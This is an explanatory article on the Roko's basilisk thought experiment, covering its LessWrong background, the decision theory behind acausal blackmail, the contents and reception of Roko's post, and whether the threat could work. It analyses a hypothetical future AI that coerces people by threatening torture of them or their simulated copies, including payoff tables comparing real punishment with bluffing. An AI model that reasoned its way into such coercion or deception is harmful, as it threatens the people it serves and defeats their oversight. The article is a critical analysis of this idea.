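# Roko's basilisk: the threat to torture simulated copies and how the public received it

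## What did LessWrong readers in 2010 believe about AI, choice and copied minds?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI) that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to create it. In the best-known version, an otherwise benevolent AI punishes these people by torturing simulated copies of them. A user called Roko posted the thought experiment on the web forum LessWrong on 23 July 2010. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years, and the ban made the thought experiment famous.

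Roko was writing for forum regulars and took most of his premises for granted. Some were ordinary philosophy, but others were almost unknown outside the forum, and a newcomer in 2010 would have had trouble telling which were which.

### The forum and its cause

LessWrong was then less than eighteen months old. Yudkowsky had been writing about human rationality on Overcoming Bias, a group blog, alongside the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he moved his essays to his own community site. Readers call these essays the Sequences, and the forum's vocabulary comes largely from them. In *2011 Survey Results*, which tallied 1,090 questionnaires from the forum, 23% of respondents said they had read nearly all of the Sequences and 8% had never looked at them. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties, and computing was the most common field. About 62% were consequentialists, meaning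 that they judged an act by its results. The survey came more than a year after Roko's post, but most of its probability estimates were within a point or two of those from a smaller survey in 2009, so it is probably a fair guide to the forum's readers in between, or at least to those willing to fill in questionnaires.

Yudkowsky also worked at the small non-profit behind the forum, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It studied superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI could kill people without being malicious. The forum's usual example was an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Even on LessWrong, only 16.5% of the 2011 respondents picked unfriendly AI as the risk they feared most,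 slightly fewer than picked an engineered pandemic.

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that reliably preserves human values. One problem with building it is that people are unsure what they value, and a machine that locked in one century's morality would also preserve its mistakes. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV was an aspiration without a working method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, still listed it as a candidate for the best solution and warned that it might be very difficult to implement.

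The argument for giving money to SIAI was that if superintelligence is coming, and will go badly unless somebody first solves the problem of its values, then a handful of people working on that problem might improve the odds for everyone alive. Anna Salamon, who worked at SIAI, roughly estimated in a talk that every $100 of funding would save about 800 lives. With almost seven billion people in the world, eight lives per dollar means that each dollar lowers the chance of everybody dying by a little over one in a billion. Nobody had any way to measure this effect, and one forum reader remarked that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a large answer is probably wrong.

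Economists and utilitarians routinely multiply a small probability by a large benefit, but people disagreed about whether anyone should act on probabilities this speculative. In August 2010, commenters debated this on the blog of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. Paul Crowley asked how even the most efficient charity for people now alive could match one that slightly reduced existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future for good. Robert Daoust replied that he preferred to help the living, because those benefits are actual and risks are "only 'risks'".

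SIAI was small enough for one donor to matter. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), its staff listed four full-time salaries between $36,000 and $80,000 and a fellowship programme that cost about $15,000 a month. Consequentialists who accepted the calculation had no obvious place to stop giving. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, the post that preceded the basilisk, Roko (2010) described the socially optimal donation as "almost everything". He said he knew of nobody who had given 99.5% of their disposable income, and argued that people around an altruist tend to punish the altruism. But in the replies to *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, an SIAI appeal on the forum at the end of 2010, one reader reported giving $2,700, the entire balance of a bank account.

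### Newcomb's problem

The post also depended on a dispute about what it means to choose rationally. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle at the centre of that dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already made her guess and left. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and put nothing in it if she expected you to take both.

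Suppose you treat your own choice as evidence about what she did. The expected winnings are then:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these sums, taking one box earns more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes anyway. They think a rational agent weighs only what an action will bring about, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this by imagining that the opaque box has no back, so a friend standing behind it can see the contents but cannot signal to you. Whatever she sees, she knows that you will leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes than if you take one. Causal theorists answer that if people who reason this way keep ending up poor,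 it is because the predictor has decided to reward irrationality.

It is a better answer than it may look, because the rival rule, evidential decision theory, also has problems. Evidential theorists choose the action they would be gladdest to learn they had taken. In his paper, Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people like chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum offers slight protection. Of the people with the gene, 89% die if they chew gum and 99% die if they do not. Chewing gum would be evidence that you have the gene, so the evidential rule seems to recommend abstaining, even though abstaining raises your risk of death.

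Philosophers had not settled Newcomb's problem by 2010, and still have not. The causal view was more widely accepted. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it the modern academic standard, although the paper goes on to argue against it. Five months before Roko's post, *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argued that the two sides make different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction are connected, and so are analysing different games. A reader who took one box therefore held the less popular view in a serious academic debate.

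### Timeless decision theory, trade and blackmail

Yudkowsky wanted a rule under which an agent would take one box and also chew the gum. According to LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* page, the motivation was the view that rationality should be about winning, meaning that it should get agents what they want whether or not their conduct looks reasonable. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) sketched the result for forum readers. An agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the computation it carries out, wherever else that computation runs, including in simulations. His illustration is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. If you see 56,088 on the Martian display, you know what the Venusian one shows, even though no signal has passed between them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of you corresponds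 to the second calculator, so choosing one box also settles what an accurate model of you had already concluded.

This affects promises and threats. Causal theorists agree that if you get the chance before the predictor makes her guess, you should bind yourself to take one box, because doing so would cause her to fill it. Decision theorists call this precommitment. A timeless agent doesn't need to bind itself, because when it chooses, it does what it would have wanted to commit to earlier.

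The prisoner's dilemma shows the same reasoning with two players. Yudkowsky and Soares put an agent and her perfect psychological twin in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The causal theorist defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The timeless agent cooperates, because the two are certain to make the same choice and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the twin does not have to be exact. With the dollar amounts above and an opponent who makes the same move as you 90% of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of $900,000 and defecting $101,000. Many academic decision theorists defend defecting even against a perfect copy. LessWrong readers leaned the other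 way. In a 2009 poll on the forum, 96 of the 133 who gave a usable answer said they would cooperate with a fellow reader.

Acausal trade extends this to strangers who can never meet. For example, two civilisations might be too far apart to exchange a light signal, and one might care about forests and the other about music. If each has good reason to think that the other reasons as it does, the first can write some music and the second can plant a few forests, each expecting the other to have reached the same conclusion. Caspar Oesterheld later worked out a version of this for a universe large enough to hold many such civilisations.

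Acausal blackmail uses a threat instead of a bargain. LessWrong's own account of the basilisk explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that somebody will run after Alice's lifetime, and she knows his source code exactly. According to that code, Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Bob does not exist yet and sends her no message, so the threat can influence her only through her knowledge of how he will behave. Most of the forum came to disagree with Roko about whether it should influence her.

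Timeless decision theory was the post's assumption most specific to LessWrong, though similar ideas existed elsewhere. The writer Douglas Hofstadter had already argued for cooperation between like-minded players under the name "superrationality", and Yudkowsky presented his theory as a formal version of that idea. But readers in July 2010 had only a sketch of the theory, and they were not discussing the full paper until late September. The sketch listed several gaps, and in the comments under it Yudkowsky added another, the problem of "who acts first" when two timeless agents negotiate. He compared going further to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. This problem applies directly to blackmail, since a blackmailer wins by having already committed.

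### Minds on computers and branching worlds

A simulated copy can suffer only if a computer can hold a mind. Most people on LessWrong thought of a mind as a pattern of information processing that runs on neurons but could also run on suitable hardware. This view is close to what philosophers call functionalism, which was a mainstream position long before the forum existed but has always had prominent opponents. The 2011 survey had no question directly about it. The median respondent did put the chance that "ontologically basic mental entities", such as souls, exist at zero. Someone who rejects such entities has one less reason to doubt that a machine could think, but may still have others. Respondents were also familiar with the idea of simulated people. Their median estimate of the chance that we live in a simulation was 5%, and a quarter of them put it at 33% or higher. Whether a copy of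 you would *be* you is a separate and much harder question.

Roko's post also included a lottery scheme for would-be donors, a detail seldom needed to retell the story. The scheme relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a quantum event with two possible outcomes has both, each in its own branch of the universe. In *Cheating Omega*, a forum post about outwitting Newcomb's predictor, the narrator installs a phone app that works as a quantum coin flip, so that heads comes up in one branch and tails in the other. Picking lottery numbers this way does not improve a gambler's odds, because she wins in only a tiny share of the branches. But she can tell herself that some version of her really wins and can spend the money on a good cause.

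Many worlds is one of several interpretations of quantum mechanics, and no experiment has decided between them. Yudkowsky had argued for it at length, and his readers gave it a median probability of 65% in both 2009 and 2011. Those with the closest ties to the forum gave it a higher probability.

### Information hazards and the word "basilisk"

An information hazard is true or plausible information whose spread can cause harm. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are an uncontroversial example, and governments routinely keep such things secret. The danger usually lies in what somebody might do with the information, but on LessWrong a "basilisk" meant information that harms the person who learns it.

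The name "basilisk" comes from science fiction, which took it from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In David Langford's short story "BLIT", which the British magazine *Interzone* published in 1988, researchers have discovered images that crash the human mind much as bad data crashes a program. A terrorist called Robbo stencils one of them, the Parrot, on walls, wearing goggles that distort his sight so that he never sees it clearly. The police catch him, and four of them die from looking at the stencil. In his cell, Robbo starts to piece the image together from the blurred fragments he remembers. He tries to stop thinking about it but cannot, and it kills him.

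## What did Roko's post say, and were simulated copies in it?

Roko published two posts on consecutive days, and the second is hard to follow without the first. On 22 July 2010, in *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*, he asked why people give so little to efficient charities. In a market, a baker who wants money has to make bread that other people want, so her self-interest feeds them. Roko wrote that capitalism makes people into "efficient little utilitarians". Charity has no comparable mechanism. When somebody pays to lower the risk of human extinction, everyone alive and everyone who might live later benefits, but the donor bears the whole cost.

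Part of that burden is social. Friends find the donor strange, and the donor has less money for things that signal status. Potential partners may stay away for the sake of the children they hope to have. Roko gave the example of someone "vitally important in the existential risks movement" whose partner wanted them to do less for the cause and more for the relationship. The title refers to this burden, and the next day he offered ways to escape it.

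### The threat to donors

Roko titled his post of 23 July "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki edited by volunteers, includes a long extract in its article *Roko's basilisk*. The extract opens with an "ominous possibility" about a "positive singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level and turns out to be friendly. Roko feared that the resulting AI, which he called a singleton, "may have precommitted to punish" potential donors who had known about existential risk and had given less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing it.

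RationalWiki's editors reconstruct why a friendly AI might punish half-hearted donors, starting from the more than 150,000 people who die every day. An AI that could have prevented most of those deaths has a reason to want to have existed sooner, since a week's delay means about a million more deaths. It cannot change the past, but if people in 2010 can work out how such an AI would treat them, its policy can influence them before it exists, much as your way of choosing influences what Newcomb's predictor puts in the box. A policy of punishing half-hearted donors might have led them to give more. The threat would then provide the incentive for charity that Roko had found missing the day before.

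Roko hedged most of this. He wrote that it "seems to be" what an AI built on CEV "might do if it were an acausal decision-maker", meaning one that takes account of how its policy influences people who can only predict it. He was more stubborn in the comments. When somebody objected that even one in a billion was too high a probability for such an AI, he asked why the probability should be so small and said that 10<sup>50</sup> lives were at stake. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10<sup>48</sup> lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing that is still worth 10<sup>39</sup>. The argument for donating to SIAI multiplied a small probability by a large benefit in the same way, and with numbers this large, that reasoning would justify almost any cruelty to a small group of donors.

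The threatened group was small. People who were ignoring the problem in 2010 would wake up to a world of "fun and plenty", while the "living hell" was for "a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". Roko suggested the least generous half. This does not quite match his other description of the victims as everyone who gave less than 100%. That would include practically every donor, since he had written the day before that he knew of nobody who had given even 99.5%.

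The idea was only partly Roko's. In March 2010 Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the forum, had posted about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of timeless decision theory, drawing on what Yudkowsky had described at an SIAI workshop. According to RationalWiki, people inside SIAI were discussing something like the basilisk by July, when Roko was an intern there. He may have been the first to publish a worry that several people shared.

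### Why thinking about it makes it worse

Roko thought that giving more out of fear would backfire. If you are thinking like that, he wrote, the AI is "even more likely to want to punish you".

He reasoned that punishing somebody who never considered the AI's policy achieves nothing, because the policy cannot have affected what that person gave. But somebody who has followed the argument can run a rough version of the AI's reasoning in her head, and may change her behaviour as a result. The threat could work on her, so she is worth threatening. If this is right, reading the post puts a previously safe reader at risk, which is why people came to call the idea a basilisk.

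Roko also anticipated the objection that nobody would take such a far-fetched punishment seriously enough to act on it. He wrote that one person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about it "to the point of having terrible nightmares". He needed this anecdote because an AI would gain nothing from a threat that didn't change what people did. But the nightmares are not enough to show that the threat would change behavior, because a person can fear a punishment without donating more, and Roko did not report that this person had given more.

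Roko called the punishment unjust and said it was the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

### The lottery ticket

The "quantum billionaire" in the title refers to Roko's proposed way out. According to RationalWiki, he advised donors to buy a lottery ticket after firmly committing to give all the winnings to AI research. If the many-worlds interpretation is true and the draw depends on a quantum event, some version of the donor wins and makes an enormous gift. Roko thought this would fulfill the donor's side of the bargain with the AI. It would also ease the burden he had described the day before, since few partners would object to the price of a ticket.

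It is doubtful that the trick works even if one accepts everything else in the post. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million. The average gift, weighting each branch by its probability, is 50 cents. Donating the dollar directly would raise twice as much, and donating a salary would raise vastly more, so an AI that wanted the cause to receive as much money as possible would not be satisfied with the ticket. The scheme could make sense if one huge gift achieves things that many small gifts cannot, or if the AI judges donors by what they commit to pay and ignores what they pay on average. A utilitarian AI of the sort Roko described has no obvious reason to judge people by their commitments alone.

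The plan also involved acausal trade with *unfriendly* AIs in other branches, which RationalWiki mentions without explaining what either side would get. Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this.

### What Roko was arguing for

Roko concluded that CEV should be replaced with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". He stated this most clearly in the comments, after a commenter called Gerard pointed out that threats of torture would hardly bring in donations and were more likely to produce a "pitchfork-wielding mob storming the gates of SIAI". Roko agreed, writing, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Many later readers instead took the post as an attempt to recruit people by warning them that a powerful AI was coming and would punish anyone who failed to help.

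Roko was objecting to CEV in particular, not to friendly AI in general. He argued that if an AI built on CEV would torment people who had given half their income to prevent human extinction, then something was wrong with CEV, and SIAI should choose another goal for the AI before anyone built it.

Roko and the imagined recruiter agree that an AI built on CEV would punish half-hearted donors. The recruiter adds that somebody is going to build this AI, and concludes that you should donate while you can. Roko concludes that nobody should build it, because the punishment would be intolerable. A reader who sees only the shared premise can't tell which argument it belongs to.

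Roko's post presented this conclusion confusingly, which partly explains why people misread him. Its title promised solutions for donors, and the solution it offered would have sent the winnings to AI research. Roko was also working at an organisation that depended on donations and told supporters that each dollar might save eight lives. It isn't surprising that a threat against stingy donors looked like fundraising when it came from someone who worked there.

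Yudkowsky made the confusion worse by deleting the post and its comments, including the exchange about pitchforks. His ban then discouraged people who had read the thread from explaining it on the forum, and for several years most outsiders depended on RationalWiki. Its editors recorded Roko's remark about replacing CEV and noted that part of his motive was to point out a possible flaw in the proposal. But their article opens by comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. They describe the basilisk as suggesting that people should accept certain ideas about AI "or financially support their development", but give no example of anyone using the argument to raise money. Their extract from the post also leaves out Roko's sentence saying that this was what CEV might do, although it keeps a later reference to the "CEV-singleton".

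Other writers repeated the comparison. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), on the network Freethought Blogs, calls the idea "a sort of a transhumanist Pascal's Wager" and recommends RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject". Pascal wanted his readers to believe in God, so people who learn of the basilisk through this comparison will tend to assume that Roko wanted his readers to donate.

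### Were there copies?

The passage that writers usually quote from Roko's post doesn't mention simulated copies, although they are central to the best-known version of the story. It doesn't contain the word "torture" either, although commenters used that word. Roko wrote that the world after the singularity might be a living hell for "current" existential risk reducers and pleasant for people who were "currently" ignoring the problem. The natural reading is that both groups are still alive when the AI arrives. Someone who expected superintelligence within her own lifetime could fear this punishment without any opinion on whether a computer program could be her.

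At least one forum member, Mitchell Porter, remembered it that way. In a comment that RationalWiki preserves, he described the "original" basilisk as an AI that "will send you to transhuman hell after the singularity" and did not mention a copy.

RationalWiki's editors summarise the post differently. They write that the AI might simulate the donors twice, first to predict their behaviour and then to punish the simulation for that predicted behaviour, so as to influence the original person. By their account, the post did include simulated copies, but Roko did not use the argument, which Armstrong had published in February 2010, that the reader might already be one of them.

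The editors cite a cached copy of the deleted post, so their summary deserves some weight. But they paraphrase the part about simulations and don't quote a sentence in which Roko had the AI punish a copy. Their paraphrase of the previous day's post goes further than its source. They report that partners had threatened to leave "some SIAI donors" for giving away too much of the couple's money. The line they cite is about one person, whose partner wanted them to participate less, and the editors acknowledge in a footnote that it "does not mention money". They could have overstated the part about simulations in the same way.

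If Roko wrote that the AI would simulate donors to predict them, a summariser could easily have gone further and written that the AI would punish the simulations. In this kind of argument, the donor has to model the AI to know what it would do, and the AI has to model the donor to know whether a threat would work on her. Neither task requires torturing a model. Porter later made up an example, also in RationalWiki's article, in which an AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert simulates Tom only to find out about him, and threatens the puppies rather than the simulation.

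The copies may also have come from the discussion under the post. Soon after the deletion, a forum user recalled that a commenter called PeerInfinity had brought up "rescue simulations" there. The user then imagined a friendly AI that cannot undo past suffering and so runs many simulated histories in which somebody steps in before the worst happens. This AI also creates simulated people, but out of kindness. Readers of the thread were therefore already thinking about what a future AI might do with reconstructions of the past, whether or not Roko had written about them.

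Later accounts do little to settle what Roko wrote, because many of them trace back to RationalWiki and so are not independent evidence. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, cites RationalWiki's copy of the post. A MetaFilter thread from June 2014, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, repeats RationalWiki's wording almost exactly, then warns newcomers that "(a perfect future simulation of) you" may now be in danger.

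The quoted passages show at most that Roko threatened living donors with punishment by a friendly AI. RationalWiki's editors may be right that he also had the AI punish simulations of them, but the threat in those passages doesn't depend on simulations. In later retellings, it often does. In Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, as quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), the AI offers not to make and torture "a perfect copy of your mind" if you help to build it quickly. In that version, the AI uses the threat to recruit helpers, and the copy is the only victim.

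## Would the threat work?

Whether the AI punishes living donors or copies of them, the threat can influence people now only if several things are true together. Roko didn't number his premises, but his argument needs at least these five:

1. Once the AI exists, it punishes people who did not help, although punishing them can no longer bring it any help.
2. Some people who expect the punishment help more than they otherwise would.
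3. Those people know enough about the AI to tell a real threat from a bluff.
4. The AI is willing to torture people for the sake of having existed sooner.
5. An AI like this is likely enough to matter, and no other possible AI gives people an equally good reason to do the opposite.

The version with copies also needs people to care what happens to a copy, which is a separate question.

No well-known defence of the argument seems to have appeared in a philosophy journal. The most detailed defence is probably a LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which goes through the forum's reasons for dismissing the basilisk one at a time and argues that they are inconclusive.

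### Punishing people for the past

By the time the AI exists, the people of 2010 have already given their money or kept it. Torturing them uses resources that the AI could spend on something else, and it cannot bring the AI into being any earlier. Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection, and Yudkowsky later called it the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. The objection is decisive against an AI that uses causal decision theory, because such an AI might wish that people had feared it but would gain nothing by hurting them afterwards.

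An AI using timeless decision theory could still have a reason to punish, because it would judge punishment as a policy, by its effect on everybody who could foresee it, including the donors of 2010. Yudkowsky granted this on Reddit in 2014, writing that most arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly arguments against the obvious objection to the basilisk, that punishment can't change the past. Somebody who would cooperate with her psychological twin therefore needs a better objection.

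But it isn't clear why the AI would be timeless. A causal AI that can rewrite itself would see the advantage of becoming an agent that keeps its promises and carries out its threats. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would make this change only for situations that begin after the rewrite, and would still treat earlier predictions as fixed. If so, a causal AI could improve itself indefinitely without ever gaining a reason to punish the donors of 2010. A forum user called Tailcalled raised a similar objection to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. Its author replied that in Newcomb's problem, agents who treat their decision as settling the prediction end up richer, so an AI that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can would benefit from reasoning the same way. Only an AI that already counts benefits of this kind would accept that answer, so somebody would probably have to build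 the timeless reasoning in from the start.

### What the AI would gain

Suppose that one person's help is worth 100 to the AI and that punishing one person costs it 1. A share *q* of people help because of the threat, and the AI punishes everybody else. Its average gain per person is then:

100*q* − (1 − *q*) = 101*q* − 1

An AI that lets people expect punishment but never carries it out gains 100*q*, as long as nobody detects the bluff. These numbers are only illustrative.

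| Share who help because of the threat | Gain from real punishment | Gain from an undetected bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 |
| 1 in 101 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 4.05 | 5 |

The threat doesn't have to frighten many people. If the AI gains 100 units from each person who gives in and loses one unit for each person it punishes, it breaks even when one person in 101 gives in, and comes out ahead when more do.

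Bluffing yields more in every row, though. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than use resources to carry it out. A player in the prisoner's dilemma faces the same temptation, because she does best by convincing the other player that she will cooperate and then defecting. Real punishment yields more only if enough people would see through a bluff. With *q* at 5%, more than 19% of the would-be helpers must be able to tell the difference for bluffing to yield less than 4.05.

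*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the AI could reduce its loss from punishing by torturing people only in a small, random selection of possible worlds. If it carried out one punishment in a hundred, the loss in the 5% case would fall from 0.95 to 0.0095, leaving almost no difference for the AI between punishing and bluffing. But anyone who understood this policy would also know that she had only a 1% chance of being punished. The AI would have to make the punishment much worse to frighten her as much as before, and she would still need a way to know that it wasn't bluffing.

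Fear can also turn people against the AI. If the threat makes 5% of people help the project and another 5% obstruct it to the same extent, their efforts cancel out, and the AI still has to spend resources on the punishments. Roko himself was in the second group, since he wanted CEV replaced.

### Refusing to pay

If nobody gives in to the threat, punishing people only wastes the AI's resources, so an AI that foresees this has no reason to punish. In the original thread, Yudkowsky therefore advised taking part in acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring acausal blackmail.

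Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a case, which they call the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and she has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, it automatically notifies the victim, and only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to get the money.

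Causal and evidential agents both pay, because once the program is running it is better to lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely blackmail either of them. Fiona, the paper's third agent, follows functional decision theory, which develops the idea behind timeless decision theory. She refuses to pay even after receiving the letter, because refusing is the better policy. If the blackmailer foresaw that Fiona would pay, she would start the program and Fiona would lose $1,000, but if she foresaw a refusal, she would leave Fiona alone.

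Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is an odd conclusion. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends a letter to someone who would refuse, but one who sometimes errs will send letters to some people who refuse and lose the million. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, and Fiona still refuses. Above 0.1%, she pays because paying is cheaper. (The paper has her paying at an error rate of 0.011%, presumably a misprint for 0.11%.) So under the theory, whether to defy a threat like this depends on how accurate the blackmailer is.

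The basilisk is harder to deter than the human blackmailer in one respect. The blackmailer loses $1,000,000 if her victim refuses, so she has to be about 99.9% sure of payment before she starts. The AI in the payoff example loses only 1 and needs only about a 1% chance that somebody will give in, so it could still gain by threatening a population that consisted mostly of refusers. One person's refusal would then protect her only if the AI could tell her apart from people who might yield.

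RationalWiki's editors reply that if the AI cannot predict your refusal, its simulation of you is too poor to bargain with, or too unlike you to count as you. That is a reasonable answer to an AI that punishes copies, but an AI that punished living people indiscriminately wouldn't need an accurate simulation of any of them. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the reasoning behind the threat is so general that nobody can count on being exempt from it. Plenty of people are deeply disturbed by the basilisk, and some of them seem likely to act on their fear. This is the best part of the defence because it doesn't depend on any particular reader giving in, although it does assume that the AI would punish people whether or not the threat could have moved them.

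The author also writes for readers who worry that they learned about refusing too late. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a similar worry under the name "retro blackmail". A researcher obtains a wealthy AI's original source code and considers releasing a virus that will cost her and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays her $100 million. The AI can still rewrite itself to refuse, but she already has the old code. A causal agent thinks the rewrite cannot affect her prediction, and might even pay $49 million to avoid rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to reason that the researcher will predict its decision to rewrite itself by studying the old code, and that a late commitment therefore still works.

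All of this depends on being able to work out what else would be different if a fixed piece of reasoning had reached another conclusion, which is like asking what else would change if 6,288 + 1,048 had a different sum. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of such "logical counterfactuals". Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares still had no way for an agent to learn from observation which parts of the world depend on its reasoning, and they did not know whether their theory was the best available. There seems to be no general proof that theories of this family resist blackmail, and no proof that they give in to it.

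A rule against blackmail also has to distinguish it from trade. Bob is trading if he helps Alice when she pays him and otherwise leaves her alone, but he is blackmailing her if he hurts her when she doesn't pay. The difference depends on what Bob would have done if the two had never considered each other, which is hard to say for a future AI.

### Knowing the blackmailer

Another of Yudkowsky's objections would hold even with a complete decision theory. Alice could be blackmailed only because she knew Bob's source code exactly, and nobody knows the source code of a future superintelligence. In a 2014 comment that RationalWiki preserves, Yudkowsky wrote that even if the idea were right in outline, a victim would need more technical detail about the AI than anyone on Earth has, himself included. He compared this to needing fairly detailed knowledge of Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monster, before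 Cthulhu would start trying to eat your soul. On Reddit he added that people couldn't set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

The objection is stronger than a general complaint that the future is uncertain. Suppose the AI somebody eventually builds decides not to punish anyone. That decision would not have changed what a reader of Roko's post expected in 2010, because her expectation came from the post and not from the AI. The AI therefore receives whatever help the post produced, whether or not it punishes the people who didn't help. In terms of the payoff example, nobody can detect a bluff, so the AI has no reason to carry out the threat, and it doesn't need to make the threat either because Roko already made it.

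RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. People can predict one another fairly well by using their own minds as models, but what they imagine a superintelligence doing is likely to be a story based on their own fears.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that a detailed model may not be necessary, because the AI's reasoning and the reader's are linked by a simple question they both consider, whether it would benefit such an AI to torture people who chose not to help. The paper acknowledges that the answer "yes" confirms itself and that "no" might too. It favours "yes" because so many people remain disturbed after hearing the counterarguments. But their distress is weak evidence even about whether they would help, and it tells us very little about what a superintelligence would decide.

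A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggested a better test. Somebody could write a program, or at least an outline of one, for an agent that reasons itself into believing it is a victim of acausal blackmail. Others could then check whether each step of its reasoning was valid.

### Whether the AI would be willing

Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at roughly zero. He said that if he ever expected a particular design to do this, he would build a different AI. Humanity's considered values presumably include a horror of torture. Roko thought that an AI adding up lives could accept the suffering of a few for the sake of many. CEV was never defined precisely enough for anyone to calculate which of them was right, but Roko's reading of it gives oddly little weight to something most people care about a great deal.

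The post's author avoids this dispute by replacing the friendly AI, which "seems unlikely to exist", with one that pursues its own goals. The new AI has no moral objection to torture. It also can offer its helpers only safety from itself, so the sensible response to the threat would be to stop anyone from building it.

The science fiction writer Charlie Stross questioned whether the AI would hold people responsible. If it emerges from a simple "seed" program that improves itself over many generations, people alive today contribute to it only very indirectly. Stross compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child. His point was about blame, but the AI also has less incentive to punish people if their help is worth less to it. If each person's help is worth 1 to the AI instead of 100, half of the population has to give in before real punishment breaks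 even.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Pascal thought that people give up only a finite amount by believing in God and might gain an infinite reward, so even a small chance that God exists was reason enough to believe. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods. One of them might punish people who believe only out of prudence, and Pascal gives no reason to rule that god out.

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in the original thread that it was just as reasonable to imagine an opposing AI. RationalWiki's editors give the example of AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its own tortured existence. If people end up building an AI like AM, donors to AI research have the most to fear.

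Let *p* be the probability of an AI that punishes people for not helping, *r* the probability of one that punishes them for helping, and *H* the harm that either would inflict. Helping lowers your expected harm by (*p* − *r*) × *H*. If you have no reason to think *p* is larger than *r*, the threat gives you no reason to help, however large *H* is. Roko seems to have come to agree. According to RationalWiki, he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and argued that the "many gods" reply defeats both.

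*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disputes the comparison because Pascal's gods could be anything, whereas this AI would come from Earth, perhaps within decades of the people it threatens. That is a fair point, and it means that *p* and *r* need not be equal. Human engineers may well be more likely to build an AI that wants to exist than one that resents its makers.

A rival AI could have a reason to punish people even if it didn't resent them. If several groups might build a superintelligence, each possible AI would want people to help it and not the others. A user called Interstice objected that nobody could make an informed decision to obey one of so many competitors, because the rest would have a reason to punish obedience. The author answers that AIs capable of bargaining without contact, known as acausal bargaining, could also coordinate. Perhaps, but they might just as well agree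 not to torture anyone. The author finds that possibility comforting and hard to dismiss, but worries that such an agreement would cover only beings that are good at acausal bargaining, which humans are not.

A torturing AI might also face retaliation from a friendly AI built by another civilisation. If that risk reduced the space it could control by a millionth, its threats would have to raise its chances of existing by at least a millionth to be worthwhile. The author doesn't know whether they would do so, but finds it very plausible.

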